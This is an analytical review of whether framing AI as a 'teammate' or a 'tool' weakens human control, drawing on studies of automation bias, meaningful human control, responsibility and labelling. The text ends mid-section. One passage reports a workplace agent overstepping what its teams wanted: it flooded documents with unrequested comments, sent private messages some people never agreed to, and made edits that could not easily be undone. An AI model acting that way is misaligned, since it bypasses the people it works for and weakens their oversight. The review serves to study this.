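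Shneiderman offered no way to measure either axis and left objective measures to future research. Without them, people can easily place a favourite product in the top right, and the placement is hard to dispute. The meaning of the horizontal axis also shifts. Shneiderman mostly labels it "automation" but sometimes writes "automation/autonomy". *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which borrows the framework, labels it "autonomy" and still puts the ideal in the top right. A dishwasher is highly automated but makes almost no choices, so its owner loses no important control. High autonomy is much harder to defend as part of the ideal, because if autonomy means choosing and acting without approval, more autonomy over an action leaves less of it for anyone to approve. The same paper gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which makes the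 trader's authority meaningless.

### What to build instead of teammates

Shneiderman proposes four other images for designers to work from. A supertool, such as a navigation app or the Bloomberg Terminal that financial traders use, greatly extends what a person can do while the person directs it. Tele-operated devices, or "tele-bots", carry out a person's instructions at a distance. His examples are NASA's Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical system, whose maker insists that "robots don't perform surgery" and that the surgeon does, by guiding instruments from a console. An active appliance, such as a dishwasher or rice cooker, uses sensors and timers to do its job once somebody has set it. Control centres are rooms where people watch and direct many automated systems at once, as hospital staff do in the most advanced version of the pain-relief device.

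In 1997 Shneiderman held public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew what their users were interested in. Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control their software, and he still does. His slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". He dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because, to him, it suggests that engineers have grudgingly left room for a person in a machine's process.

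Some of these images imply little human control. Shneiderman lists implanted pacemakers as active appliances, but on his axes a pacemaker has high automation and low human control. The patient can't overrule it from one heartbeat to the next. Calling a product a tool therefore doesn't establish that anyone controls it while it runs. The accounting firm's agent is a supertool when the programmer gives it one fault at a time. When it works through the queue overnight, it is more like an active appliance, and she has the least control over it.

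### Does the teammate image lead designers astray?

Shneiderman's best-known objection to presenting AI as a teammate is that it leads users to expect too much. He asked in 2021 whether designers could deliver the perfect "teammate, buddy, assistant, or sidekick", or whether users would end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". A good colleague who says she has tested something usually has, and a person who thinks of software as a colleague may trust it in the same way.

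The committee conceded that such arguments have merit, but it does not assume that team members are equals. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a more recent paper, similarly argues that seeing AI as a prospective teammate doesn't imply human-like agency and draws attention to the need for clear lines of authority. This is a good reply for researchers, who can define their terms, but it is less convincing for firms that buy a "teammate", because buyers rarely read the definitions.

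Tool names can mislead too. Shneiderman criticises Tesla for the name "Autopilot", which he thinks suggests more ability than the system has and encourages drivers to pay less attention. The name describes a device rather than a colleague, but it caused trouble because it overstated what the product could do, and any metaphor can be used that way. Only experiments can show whether "teammate" does more harm than other names that exaggerate a system's ability.

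Some of the disagreement is only about the name. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said it is a mistake to call AI a partner, because human partners have feelings to consider, while with software only the answers matter. Karen Panetta, a dean at Tufts University, thought it "essential" for people to partner with AI, but did not want it to make decisions without them. Etzioni and Panetta might well set up the accounting firm's agent in the same way.

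Another worry is that designers who have a teammate in mind will copy people. Shneiderman distinguishes two goals of AI research, emulating human behaviour and building useful applications, and thinks designers make mistakes when they apply lessons from the first to the second. In his example, an engineer who imagines a helper for an older person builds a robot that carries plates to the kitchen after dinner. An engineer who thinks about the task might instead put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person can load the plates without waiting for a robot. Designers who model software on a colleague may also neglect abilities that only computers have, such as searching huge databases.

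The dishwasher is a better idea than the robot, but it is a poor argument against teaming. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), James McCarthy, a researcher at the American company Sonalysts, reports the criticism that tool advocates confuse a teammate of humans with a human teammate. A search dog, for example, is a teammate of humans but is not human. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, found that they work better when coordination uses the differences between people and AI than when it tries to reproduce human teamwork. Shneiderman is right that copying people is often a mistake, and many teaming researchers agree with him. The word "teammate" may still tempt designers to copy people, but he supports that claim with a few examples of badly chosen robots, which can't show how designers in general behave.

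The committee also kept the image because more capable technology needs more coordination. A spelling checker needs none, but an agent that changes forty files while a programmer is editing three of them needs a good deal, and a designer who has studied teams is more likely to make the agent warn the programmer first. Shneiderman's design rules cover part of this. He wants systems to show what they are doing, acknowledge each instruction, report progress and confirm when they have finished, which overlaps heavily with what Klein and colleagues asked of a team player. But his rules assume that a person starts the work and watches it, so they give a designer little help with an agent that should notice when the programmer is overloaded and hold back less urgent messages.

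Shneiderman also argues from which products have succeeded. In 2021 he observed that humanlike social robots were still novelties, and that tutoring programs with chatty avatars had given way to online courses in which students could see the gaps in their knowledge and set their own pace. He expected supertools and active appliances to prevail over teammates. Since then, enormous numbers of people have taken up conversational AI, and companies sell agents that take the initiative much as Maes imagined, so the market no longer supports his argument as clearly.

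According to McCarthy, critics often complain that tool advocates choose easy examples. Cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots don't involve the complex thinking, with several things happening at once, that led researchers to propose AI teammates. Shneiderman's own framework strengthens the complaint, because he reserves the combination of high automation and high human control for complex and poorly understood tasks, yet illustrates it with thermostats, ovens and lifts, which engineers understand very well.

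The Mars rovers support his case much better. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. Controllers agree on a plan, send the instructions, and study what comes back before sending more. The work is difficult and uncertain, and the rover has to handle some of it alone, but it would be odd to say that NASA had lost control. However, NASA has a room full of specialists for each rover, whereas the programmer may have one morning to review everything the agent did overnight.

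Some advocates of AI as a tool base their case less on design than on what people are owed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who want AI to enhance human flourishing, not replace human agency. It also argues that machines lack the forethought and intention that agency requires. That claim, like Group Captain Miller's remark about improvisation, weakens as machines improve. Ober and Tasioulas's view of what AI is for still applies to very capable machines, which could take over choices that people have reason to make themselves.

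### The people behind the "collaborator"

In *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, Sarkar (2023) objects to the teammate image because it hides some of the labour behind AI. To collaborate is to labour together, so he asks whose labour the machine contributes. With ordinary software, both the programmers who build it and the people who use it get paid and credited, as a camera maker and a photographer do. AI adds a third group, the people who label its training data, and a company leaves them out when it says that AI "collaborated" with a designer. Sarkar cites Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT's filters, some of whom were left with lasting mental health problems.

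Sarkar compares human-AI collaboration to the automat, a twentieth-century American restaurant where customers took meatloaf and pie from a wall of coin-operated compartments. It looked like a machine, but cooks and dishwashers worked behind the wall. In Sarkar's view, human-AI collaboration is disguised collaboration between humans at a distance. He accepts that most people who use the phrase mean well and adopted it to resist the idea of AI replacing workers.

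Sarkar is right that data labellers go uncredited, but calling AI a "tool" does not give them credit. By his own account, the tool model credits only the maker and the user. If a firm wants to acknowledge data workers, it can name them, pay them properly and publish the terms of their contracts, whatever it calls the product. *“Collaborating” with AI* suggests treating AI as a "counterpart" in a wider system of work that includes the design of the technology. This would draw attention to the labellers more reliably than calling AI a "tool" or a "collaborator".

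Sarkar's second argument is that AI would have to behave like a human collaborator "in all important respects" to be one. He points out that we don't say a carpenter collaborates with a hammer, or a surgeon with a scalpel. McCarthy's distinction applies most directly here, since a search dog would fail the same test.

### Automation tools and collaboration tools

*A Better Way to Think About AI*, by the economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google (2025), divides tools into two kinds. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, replace the user's expertise. Collaboration tools, such as chainsaws and stethoscopes, are useful only to people who bring expertise to them. On this view, a machine can be both a tool and a collaborator, and designers should ask whether it requires expertise from its user.

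The difference between automation and collaboration tools matters most when a machine is good but not flawless. An automation tool, such as a lift, has to work nearly all the time, but a collaboration tool can be wrong fairly often and still help, because the user judges its output. Autor and Manyika warn about machines that fall between the two. In one study, MIT researchers gave radiologists an AI system that read scans better than two-thirds of them could, yet on average the radiologists did no better with it than without it. They often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Its makers had built it to read scans as a radiologist would, so a doctor who disagreed with it could only accept or reject its answer.

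Autor and Manyika's other example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009 its airspeed sensors froze, and the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, faced at least nineteen warning messages, and stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout, so there is no sudden handover if the display fails. They say airlines have found that pilots using these displays damage fewer tails and tyres than automatic landing systems do.

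By this standard, renaming the agent won't solve the accounting firm's problem. If the programmer is there only to catch the occasional bad tax calculation, the agent is an automation tool with a person as its fail-safe, the arrangement Autor and Manyika most distrust. Their forecast that AI would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade already looks too cautious for programming. But their warning about this arrangement still applies to any agent reliable enough that people stop checking its work, but not reliable enough for that to be safe.

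They also state that AI cannot automate and collaborate "at the same time in the same task". This seems to contradict Shneiderman, who wants high automation and high human control together, though whether the two views conflict depends on what counts as one task.

### A photograph and a night's work

Shneiderman's favourite example of the top right is the phone camera, which combines plenty of automation with plenty of human control. It sets the aperture, finds the focus and corrects for shaking hands, while the user chooses the subject and the moment. The automation and the control mostly apply to different decisions.

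Either the camera or the photographer can choose the focus point. The camera may focus on a bush when the photographer wants the person standing behind it, but she can see this at a glance and correct it before taking the picture by touching the person on the screen. If control means being able to overrule a choice, she has it throughout. Automation and control compete only if control means making the choice, since either the camera picks the focus point or she does. She benefits from automation in the ninety-odd shots where the camera focuses correctly, and in the others she only has to tap the screen.

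Suppose the programmer asks the agent to replace the old tax module, a six-hour job, and goes home. McCarthy quotes a rule from Shneiderman and the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley for using a supertool: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". A camera's preview is very nearly the finished picture, but the programmer can preview only a plan. An hour into the job, the agent discovers that the old module rounds the tax on each line of an invoice, while the new one rounds it once at the bottom. The totals differ by a cent or two, and the plan doesn't cover rounding.

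If the agent stops to ask, the programmer controls the choice, but the choice isn't automated and the work waits until morning. If the agent chooses, the work continues, but she has control only if she later learns that there was a choice. The firm can improve her position by having the agent work on a copy of the code, list every decision that changes an amount on a bill, and leave the release to her. In the morning she reads nine decisions instead of four thousand lines of code, and can reverse any decision before a customer sees a bill. She has a lot of control over the amounts and the release but very little over how the agent wrote each function, which she may not mind.

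High automation and high control can therefore coexist in a single decision, but only if the person can see what the machine chose, judge that choice more easily than she could have made it, and reverse it in time. Photographs usually meet these conditions. A long-running agent meets them only for the decisions that someone has arranged to show her, and she can't tell from what she is shown whether anything is missing. For all other decisions, the top right of Shneiderman's diagram, where automation and control are both high, means that the machine makes some decisions and the person makes others.

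Researchers could already describe such a division with the older scale. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed applying its levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that a system could be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. Shneiderman thought this refinement still treated full automation as the goal. His two axes are a better reminder to designers to look for ways to add human control as they add automation, but they don't show which decisions the person should keep.

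### Sidekicks

Most of this debate assumes that a designer must choose between a tool and a teammate. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025; in print June 2026). The title allows for degrees and is about how to make AI, whereas the abstract opens with how people should "view" it. A firm can answer these two questions differently. It could make its agent more like a teammate, by having it warn the programmer early when a fix is going badly, while still calling it a tool.

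Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, found it unhelpful to think of AI as either a tool or a teammate when they were building software for the American military. They suggested a "sidekick" instead, like Batman's butler Alfred or Han Solo's co-pilot Chewbacca, who does some of the work himself and makes the rest easier for the hero. A good sidekick learns the hero's preferences, anticipates his needs and stays out of his way. For designers, this means automating whatever doesn't need the user's thought, fitting the system to how the user already works, being open about its limits, and choosing a simple display over a clever one. Users stay in control and can turn the automated help off.

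Three prototypes are described as sidekicks for their human users. ALFRED searches and summarises documents in the background for army intelligence analysts. MAVERICK looks for patterns in the output of missile-defence simulations. CHEWBACCA displays instructions in augmented-reality glasses so that junior mechanics can repair aircraft as experts would. CHEWBACCA doesn't fit the role of sidekick well, because it tells the mechanic what to do at every step.

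The paper explains how the teams designed these systems but gives no measurements of how well people worked with them. It does not compare the sidekick with other frameworks, and it considers only pairs of one person and one machine in high-pressure settings. Two of its three authors worked for Aptima, which owns "Sidekick" as a trademark. The name is also open to Shneiderman's original objection, since "sidekick" was on his list of images that might deceive users. Buyers should not expect software to have the loyalty that Chewbacca shows Han Solo.

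Most of the principles would work equally well as advice for designing a supertool. An analyst can ignore ALFRED's suggestions and search the documents herself. But the advice doesn't cover cases where other people's work depends on the machine. The programmer can't simply switch off an agent whose review she needs before releasing her code, at least until the firm finds another reviewer.

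## Whether teaming weakens human control

The programmer at the accounting firm still has the right to refuse any fix. Critics of teaming fear that having the agent on her team will make her unable to use that right. But her control could also weaken because the agent does so much without approval, or because the firm has divided the work badly, and each of these causes would need a different remedy.

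### Five conditions for control

Much of the thinking about human control comes from the military, where governments have spent years debating how to keep people in control of autonomous weapons. In 2019 a NATO working group described meaningful human control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence an AI system. Boardman and Butcher wrote up the group's work. According to the National Academies committee, they concluded that a person needs five things to have meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to step in, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave in its surroundings. The programmer could lose any of these and still have her formal authority.

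| Condition | How the programmer could lose it |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The agent offers a single fix while customers wait, so she can hardly refuse it. |
| Ability to affect the system | She tells the agent to leave the tax tables alone but can't tell whether it will still do so next week. |
| Time | Twenty fixes arrive overnight, and the firm releases its software at ten. |
| Understanding of the situation | She has stopped reading the fault reports, so she doesn't know what customers are complaining about. |
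| Ability to predict the system | The agent starts handling refunds, and she has never seen how it does that. |

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list six dimensions because they count understanding the system and understanding the situation separately. They treat each as a matter of degree, so a person can have plenty of time but little understanding. They also discuss "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, but the person has little influence over what happens.

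Control doesn't require someone to watch the machine constantly. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control that people exercise in advance from control in real time, and complain that writers on AI often confuse control with oversight. Boardman and McNeish note that live supervision is sometimes impossible, for example when an enemy jams communications or when there are more machines than people can follow. People then have to set limits beforehand on where, when and how a system may act. American policy on autonomous weapons similarly calls for human judgement about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but doesn't require real-time control. So the programmer can stay in control while she sleeps and the agent works, as long as someone set sensible limits beforehand and she can make sense of the results in the morning.

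### The argument and the usual reply

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Designers who build an AI system as a teammate give it more initiative than they would give a tool.
2. People who work beside such a system check less of the work and know less about it.
3. It becomes unclear who owns the outcome, so nobody feels obliged to step in.
4. People who don't check the work, don't understand it and don't feel obliged to step in cannot use their authority in time.
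5. Therefore teaming leaves people with formal authority but little effective control.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute because the person it describes fails most of the NATO group's conditions. The first three are claims about how designers and users behave, so only evidence can settle them.

Defenders of teaming usually reply that being on a team does not determine who is in charge. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) states that "control structure is independent of the team concept". On an aircraft, for example, one crew member may fly while another navigates, and the pilot may also be in command. Tsamados et al. (2024) go further and treat human-machine teaming as one of the two main approaches to keeping AI under human control, alongside supervision.

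This reply is a good answer to the claim that teammates must have equal authority, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on equality. The reply does weaken their premise about initiative, because if designers can set each member's powers separately, they can build a teammate that does very little without approval. It doesn't address the premises about checking and ownership, because a person can be formally in charge without paying attention. The committee seems to have accepted this, since it expected human-AI teams to outperform people or AI alone only if the people could understand and predict the AI system, judge how far to trust it, and control it in time.

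The reply also depends on the assumption that organisations choose their control structure deliberately. If nobody at the accounting firm is allowed to overrule the agent when its review holds up the programmer's code, the firm has given the agent formal authority over her work, perhaps without meaning to.

### Initiative in a real workplace

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that a large technology company introduced to more than 20 of its teams. "Team Agent" had its own account, followed the team's chats and documents, and acted without waiting for a request. It filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and sent people private messages. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, deliberately including some who liked the agent and some who didn't.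 The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers at the company conducted and analysed the interviews.

The case supports the premise that designers who want a teammate give it more initiative. The developers instructed the agent to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate rather than just a tool, and they made it as autonomous and proactive as possible. The results were mixed. One team arrived in the morning to find documents full of comments where the agent had flagged supposed errors, many of which were just differences between an old version and a new one. Many developers lost time dealing with the comments. On another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

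Several people described losing control in ways that match the NATO group's conditions. One participant told the agent to stop responding so much, and it agreed, but the participant had no idea what had changed in its memory. The same participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people giving it instructions. When the agent made a chain of edits to a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to isolate and undo them. Another participant objected to private messages from the agent and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them, although the company had given every team a list for deciding whom the agent could message. The team formally controlled the messages, but this didn't help someone who didn't know about the list.

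The agent could also leave people knowing more about the work. One engineer had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, when a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, the agent found that one and the lead approved it. On another team, the agent found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

The study can't show how much of the trouble came from presenting the agent as a teammate, because its friendly manner, colleague-like account and high autonomy were all introduced together. Some teams did separate them by starting the agent on low-stakes jobs within the team, as they might a new employee, and planning to give it more freedom once it had earned their trust. The agent was still a teammate, even though it had less initiative. If the company had called it a "document checker" but given it the same permissions, it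 would presumably have left the same comments. The study also can't show how common any of these problems were, because it had only 17 interviews and no comparison group.

### Looking at the boards and missing the defects

The workplace study relied on what people remembered. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) measured directly whether people check less carefully after a machine has already checked. They asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and the students had to move a small window over them with the mouse to see each part clearly. This let the researchers record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

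Some students worked alone. The researchers told the others that they were in a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm, and should double-check its results. Panda had supposedly inspected each board first, and red marks showed the defects it had found. It marked every defect correctly for the first three-quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while those who worked with Panda found 3.30. Working alone, students missed about 15 per cent of the defects, compared with 34 per cent with Panda. Yet the two groups looked at almost the same area of the boards, took about as long, and reported similar levels of effort and responsibility.

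Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with Panda kept moving the mouse but took in less of what they saw. They compare this to a study in which most of the experienced airline pilots looked at the display showing the automatic flight system's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If they are right, a firm can't verify that its programmer is checking fixes properly by recording how long she keeps each one open.

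The result is suggestive but not strong, because it depends on five defects and a fairly small group of students. The researchers had also predicted that people would search less, but they didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but apparently only on a one-sided test, since the reported test statistic would give about 0.07 on a two-sided one. The pairs probably found more defects in total than students working alone, since Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects and students alone found about 80 per cent. But the students' ability to catch the robot's mistakes, which was the reason for having them check, seems to have suffered.

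The experiment is weak evidence that teaming was the cause. Besides being on a team, the students with Panda differed from the others in that they came second, saw the red marks, and had watched their partner get everything right for most of the session. Any of these could explain the result. The pilots in the study of cockpit displays had the same trouble with equipment that few people would call a teammate.

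People also check less when they work with a reliable human partner. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and a colleague, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Those who checked second and saw that the first person made almost no mistakes checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* adds that earlier studies did not find this when the first checker was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner can make people try harder. The problem therefore seems to come from checking after a person or machine that is nearly always right. This evidence suggests that the programmer's checking is more likely to suffer as the agent improves.

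### Influence on people who make every decision

A person could check everything and make every decision but still lose some control if the AI affects what she thinks about before she decides. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) looked for this influence in two experiments.

In one study, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to sound warm for some participants and formal for the others. Afterwards, each participant discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. On average, each utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with a chatbot in the other style. The chatbot's style accounted for about one extra word in every five utterances, which is detectable but small.

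In the other experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over video calls. At fixed times, the recorded voice of an AI "Puzzle Master" gave them either useful or useless hints. The teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned and often adopted its names for things. When the hints were useless, they resisted its names for the main parts of the puzzle but still picked up its words for minor ones. The Puzzle Master made no decisions, and 77 per cent of participants did not see it as a member of their team.

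Riedl and colleagues conclude that an AI system can influence people even when they keep full formal control. This is a problem for the view that people are in charge as long as they make the decisions. It is at least as much a problem for the view that teaming is what weakens control, since the influence occurred even though most participants did not consider the voice a teammate. The researchers accept that a printed sheet of instructions would probably have a similar effect. They worry more about AI because a person can review and edit an instruction sheet but can't do the same for everything a chatbot writes.

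It is also unclear whether the influence did any harm, since hints are supposed to direct attention. People lose control of the work only if a hint draws them away from something more important, and a change in what they talk about doesn't show that this happened.

The National Academies committee describes a clearer example of harm, an experiment in which two people and a software teammate operated a remotely piloted aircraft together. The software could exchange messages with the others, but it didn't send them information before they needed it, so they had to keep asking. Over time the people began to communicate the same way, and coordination broke down across the whole team. In this case the others did depend on the software's role, which may be why its way of communicating spread. The same research also found that software that coordinated well could improve how the people worked together.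 A human newcomer can have either effect on a team, so it makes sense to ask how well the software coordinates before deciding that it shouldn't be there.

### Who owns the outcome

The evidence that teaming makes ownership unclear comes mostly from people who build AI systems. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, 15 of whom gave a second interview. The interviewers asked about situations in which people had considered using a language model, and did not themselves bring up the distinction between tools and teammates.

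The interviewees were generally comfortable when a model made suggestions and a person decided. They became uneasy when the model began to contribute to the reasoning. One user-experience researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams couldn't establish who would be responsible for systems that worked well, so they delayed or abandoned them. But interviewees liked having an AI collaborator for brainstorming, where nothing was final and a person still made the judgement.

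These interviews are weaker evidence against teaming than they appear. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a teammate as a system with "shared or ambiguous agency". If ambiguity is part of the definition, it's no surprise that teammates have unclear owners. A search dog has its own role on a rescue team, yet it's clear who is responsible for the search. The interviews also record what people worried about while designing systems, so they can't show whether anyone later failed to act because ownership was unclear.

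Several teams kept the AI system and fixed the problem by narrowing its task, adding a review step or clarifying who had the final say. One engineer recalled that the breakthrough "wasn't making the model better" but "making the role clearer". This suggests that poor role design caused the problem, although the researchers count some of these changes as making the model more like a tool.

A participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues described how requests for help in their team's group chat could end up with nobody taking responsibility for them. When Team Agent responded to a request, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with it and said nothing, while the person who had asked got no useful help. The participant called this a "bystander effect", after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Presenting the agent as a teammate may well have contributed,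 because a reply from what looks like a colleague suggests that a colleague has taken on the problem. But an automatic "we are looking into this" from an ordinary help-desk program could mislead people in the same way. This is also one person's account, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

Qadri and colleagues think "teammate" and "tool" both mislead people about who is responsible. "Teammate" suggests that the agent can answer for what it does, as a colleague would. "Tool" suggests that a particular person started the work and is responsible for the result, which isn't true of an agent that starts work itself and takes instructions from a whole team. Calling the accounting firm's agent a tool would not settle who should answer for a wrong bill.

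### Blame after a mistake and attention before it

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 people in total, in which people blamed the human more than the machine when something went wrong, even when that meant blaming themselves. This suggests that working with AI doesn't blur responsibility, since blurring might be expected to lead people to blame the machine.

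Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. Either both members were human or one was an AI system. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

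Participants consistently assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI system, by 7 to about 14 points. In the first experiment, participants who imagined themselves on the team gave themselves 48 points when working with an AI system and 41 when working with a human colleague. In the last experiment, participants gave a fictional employee called Jo 64 points when she worked with an AI system and 55 when she worked with a colleague. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified client records.

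Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Whether the AI system seemed to have a mind did not explain the effect. People may therefore blame an agent more readily if it visibly starts its own work. The researchers suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI system has broad authority.

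This counts against the idea that responsibility simply disappears when a person works with AI. But the experiments only described teams, comparing an AI partner with a human one, so they don't show that calling AI a teammate leaves responsibility as clear as calling it a tool would. They also used imagined mistakes at a bank and measured what people said about responsibility, not what they did.

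More importantly, people assign blame once they know that something has gone wrong, while the programmer has to spot the wrong tax before anyone knows. The students who worked with Panda felt as responsible as those who worked alone but still missed more defects, so feeling responsible was evidently not enough to keep them alert. The loan experiments therefore don't refute the claim that people check less. The programmer could easily check less carefully because the agent is usually right, and then take most of the blame when it makes a mistake.

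Boardman and McNeish use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Lim (2025), in *Your new teammate is a machine. Are you ready?*, recalls a fatal accident in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. The automated system had failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. Five years later, the safety driver pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge, but being legally responsible had not made the driver a reliable safeguard on the night.

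Responsibility can still improve checking if people know about it while they work. Lim reports that holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Knowing more about AI did not reliably reduce it, and in one study of medical decision software, people with moderate knowledge relied on the software most. Research on human teams likewise finds that people put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what. So the programmer might check more carefully if the firm recorded which of the agent's errors she caught and which she missed. But accountability won't give her more time if she has twenty fixes to read before ten o'clock.

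### The name, the autonomy and the role

To protect the programmer's control, the accounting firm could try renaming the agent, reducing its autonomy, or changing its role and hers. A new name might change how much she trusts the agent, and experiments on labels can test this, but she would still receive the same twenty fixes each night.

Suppose the firm reduces the agent's autonomy instead, so that it needs her approval before every change. This gives her more opportunities to stop it, and would have prevented much of the trouble with Team Agent's unwanted edits. But it gives her more control only if she has the time and attention to review the changes. She may now face two hundred decisions a day instead of twenty. If the agent is nearly always right, she could end up approving most of them without much thought, as the students uncovered the boards without taking in what was on them.

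The experiments on checking suggest that the human checker's role matters. She reviews the work of a partner that rarely makes mistakes, and people find it hard to stay alert when doing this, even if the partner is human. Autonomy makes the problem worse if it means that more finished work reaches her, but an agent with very little autonomy could cause the same problem, as Panda did by marking defects on pictures.

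The critics' argument is stronger as an objection to having people check a highly reliable system's work than as an objection to teaming. People in that role can gradually lose effective control, even though they keep their formal authority and will probably be blamed for mistakes. Thinking of AI as a teammate can lead a firm into this arrangement, because it encourages designers to let the system start and finish work alone. But a firm can create the same arrangement just as easily by buying an automatic testing tool and asking someone to look over the results.

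## What calling an AI a teammate does to its users

Calling the accounting firm's agent a teammate would not change the code it writes. The label can only have an effect through the people who read it, and they may not believe it. If the firm sends an email introducing "Max, the newest member of the product team", the programmer may still think of Max as a program, or she may already have thought of it as a colleague for months. The system's abilities, the role the firm announces for it and the role the programmer perceives are separate things, and a study of one is easily mistaken for a study of another.

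Psychologists expect the word "teammate" to affect mind perception, the extent to which people attribute agency (planning, choosing, acting) and conscious experience (sensing, feeling) to something. People attribute little of either to AI to begin with. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated the agency of AI systems between that of inanimate objects and ants, and thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

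### "Teammate" against "tool"

The most thorough work on the teammate label is *What's in a Name?* (2026), three studies by Alexandra Harris-Watson and two colleagues. They first surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least weekly. Each rated how far one AI system from work was a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate attributed more agency and more conscious experience to it. Employees who attributed more agency to the system found it more useful and easier to use. Those who attributed more experience to it had more "affective trust", which is trust based on a sense of personal care.

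This study measured how people perceived a system's role, which nobody had assigned, so they may have started to see it as a teammate because they already found it useful. To test the effect of announcing a role, the researchers asked 485 students to imagine a person or an AI system joining their team as a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI "teammate" 4.68 for agency and the AI "support" 4.35, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Ratings of conscious experience hardly differed, at 2.73 and 2.56. The label made no difference to ratings of human newcomers.

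The third study compared the labels "tool" and "teammate" by asking 505 students about an AI system that joined their team as one or the other. This time, "teammate" raised both perceived agency and perceived experience. The students also rated how useful and how easy to interact with they expected the system to be, and whether they intended to interact with it. The label had two opposite effects on these measures of acceptance.

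| Measure of acceptance | Indirect effect, through perceived agency | Direct effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intent to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The indirect effect is the increase in perceived agency caused by the word "teammate", multiplied by the increase in acceptance for each extra point of agency. The direct effect is the difference in acceptance that remains when perceived agency and experience are held equal. Among students who thought the system equally capable of planning and feeling, those who had read "teammate" would on average rate its usefulness 0.27 points lower than those who had read "tool". Because the two effects partly cancel out, the groups did not differ significantly on two of the three measures in a simple comparison.

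Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word "teammate" improves acceptance by making the system seem more capable, but also reduces it in some other way, possibly by making people fear for their jobs, which they did not test. In an interview with Hoffa, Harris-Watson also worried that employees might feel their organisation was devaluing them.

The split between the indirect gain and the direct loss is uncertain, because the researchers could assign the label at random but not how much agency each student perceived. A student who is keen on AI may rate any system as both more agentic and more useful. That would exaggerate the indirect gain, and also the direct loss, since the two must add up to the same total. The total is what matters to a firm choosing a name, and it was between zero and a small loss. The researchers acknowledge that the direct loss did not appear consistently in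 their other studies. They also excluded nearly half of the students in both experiments for inattention or for misremembering the scenario, so the results apply to people who read the label carefully.

Their advice is to consider a middle term such as "support" or "assistant". That may be sensible, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool".

### When people don't believe the label

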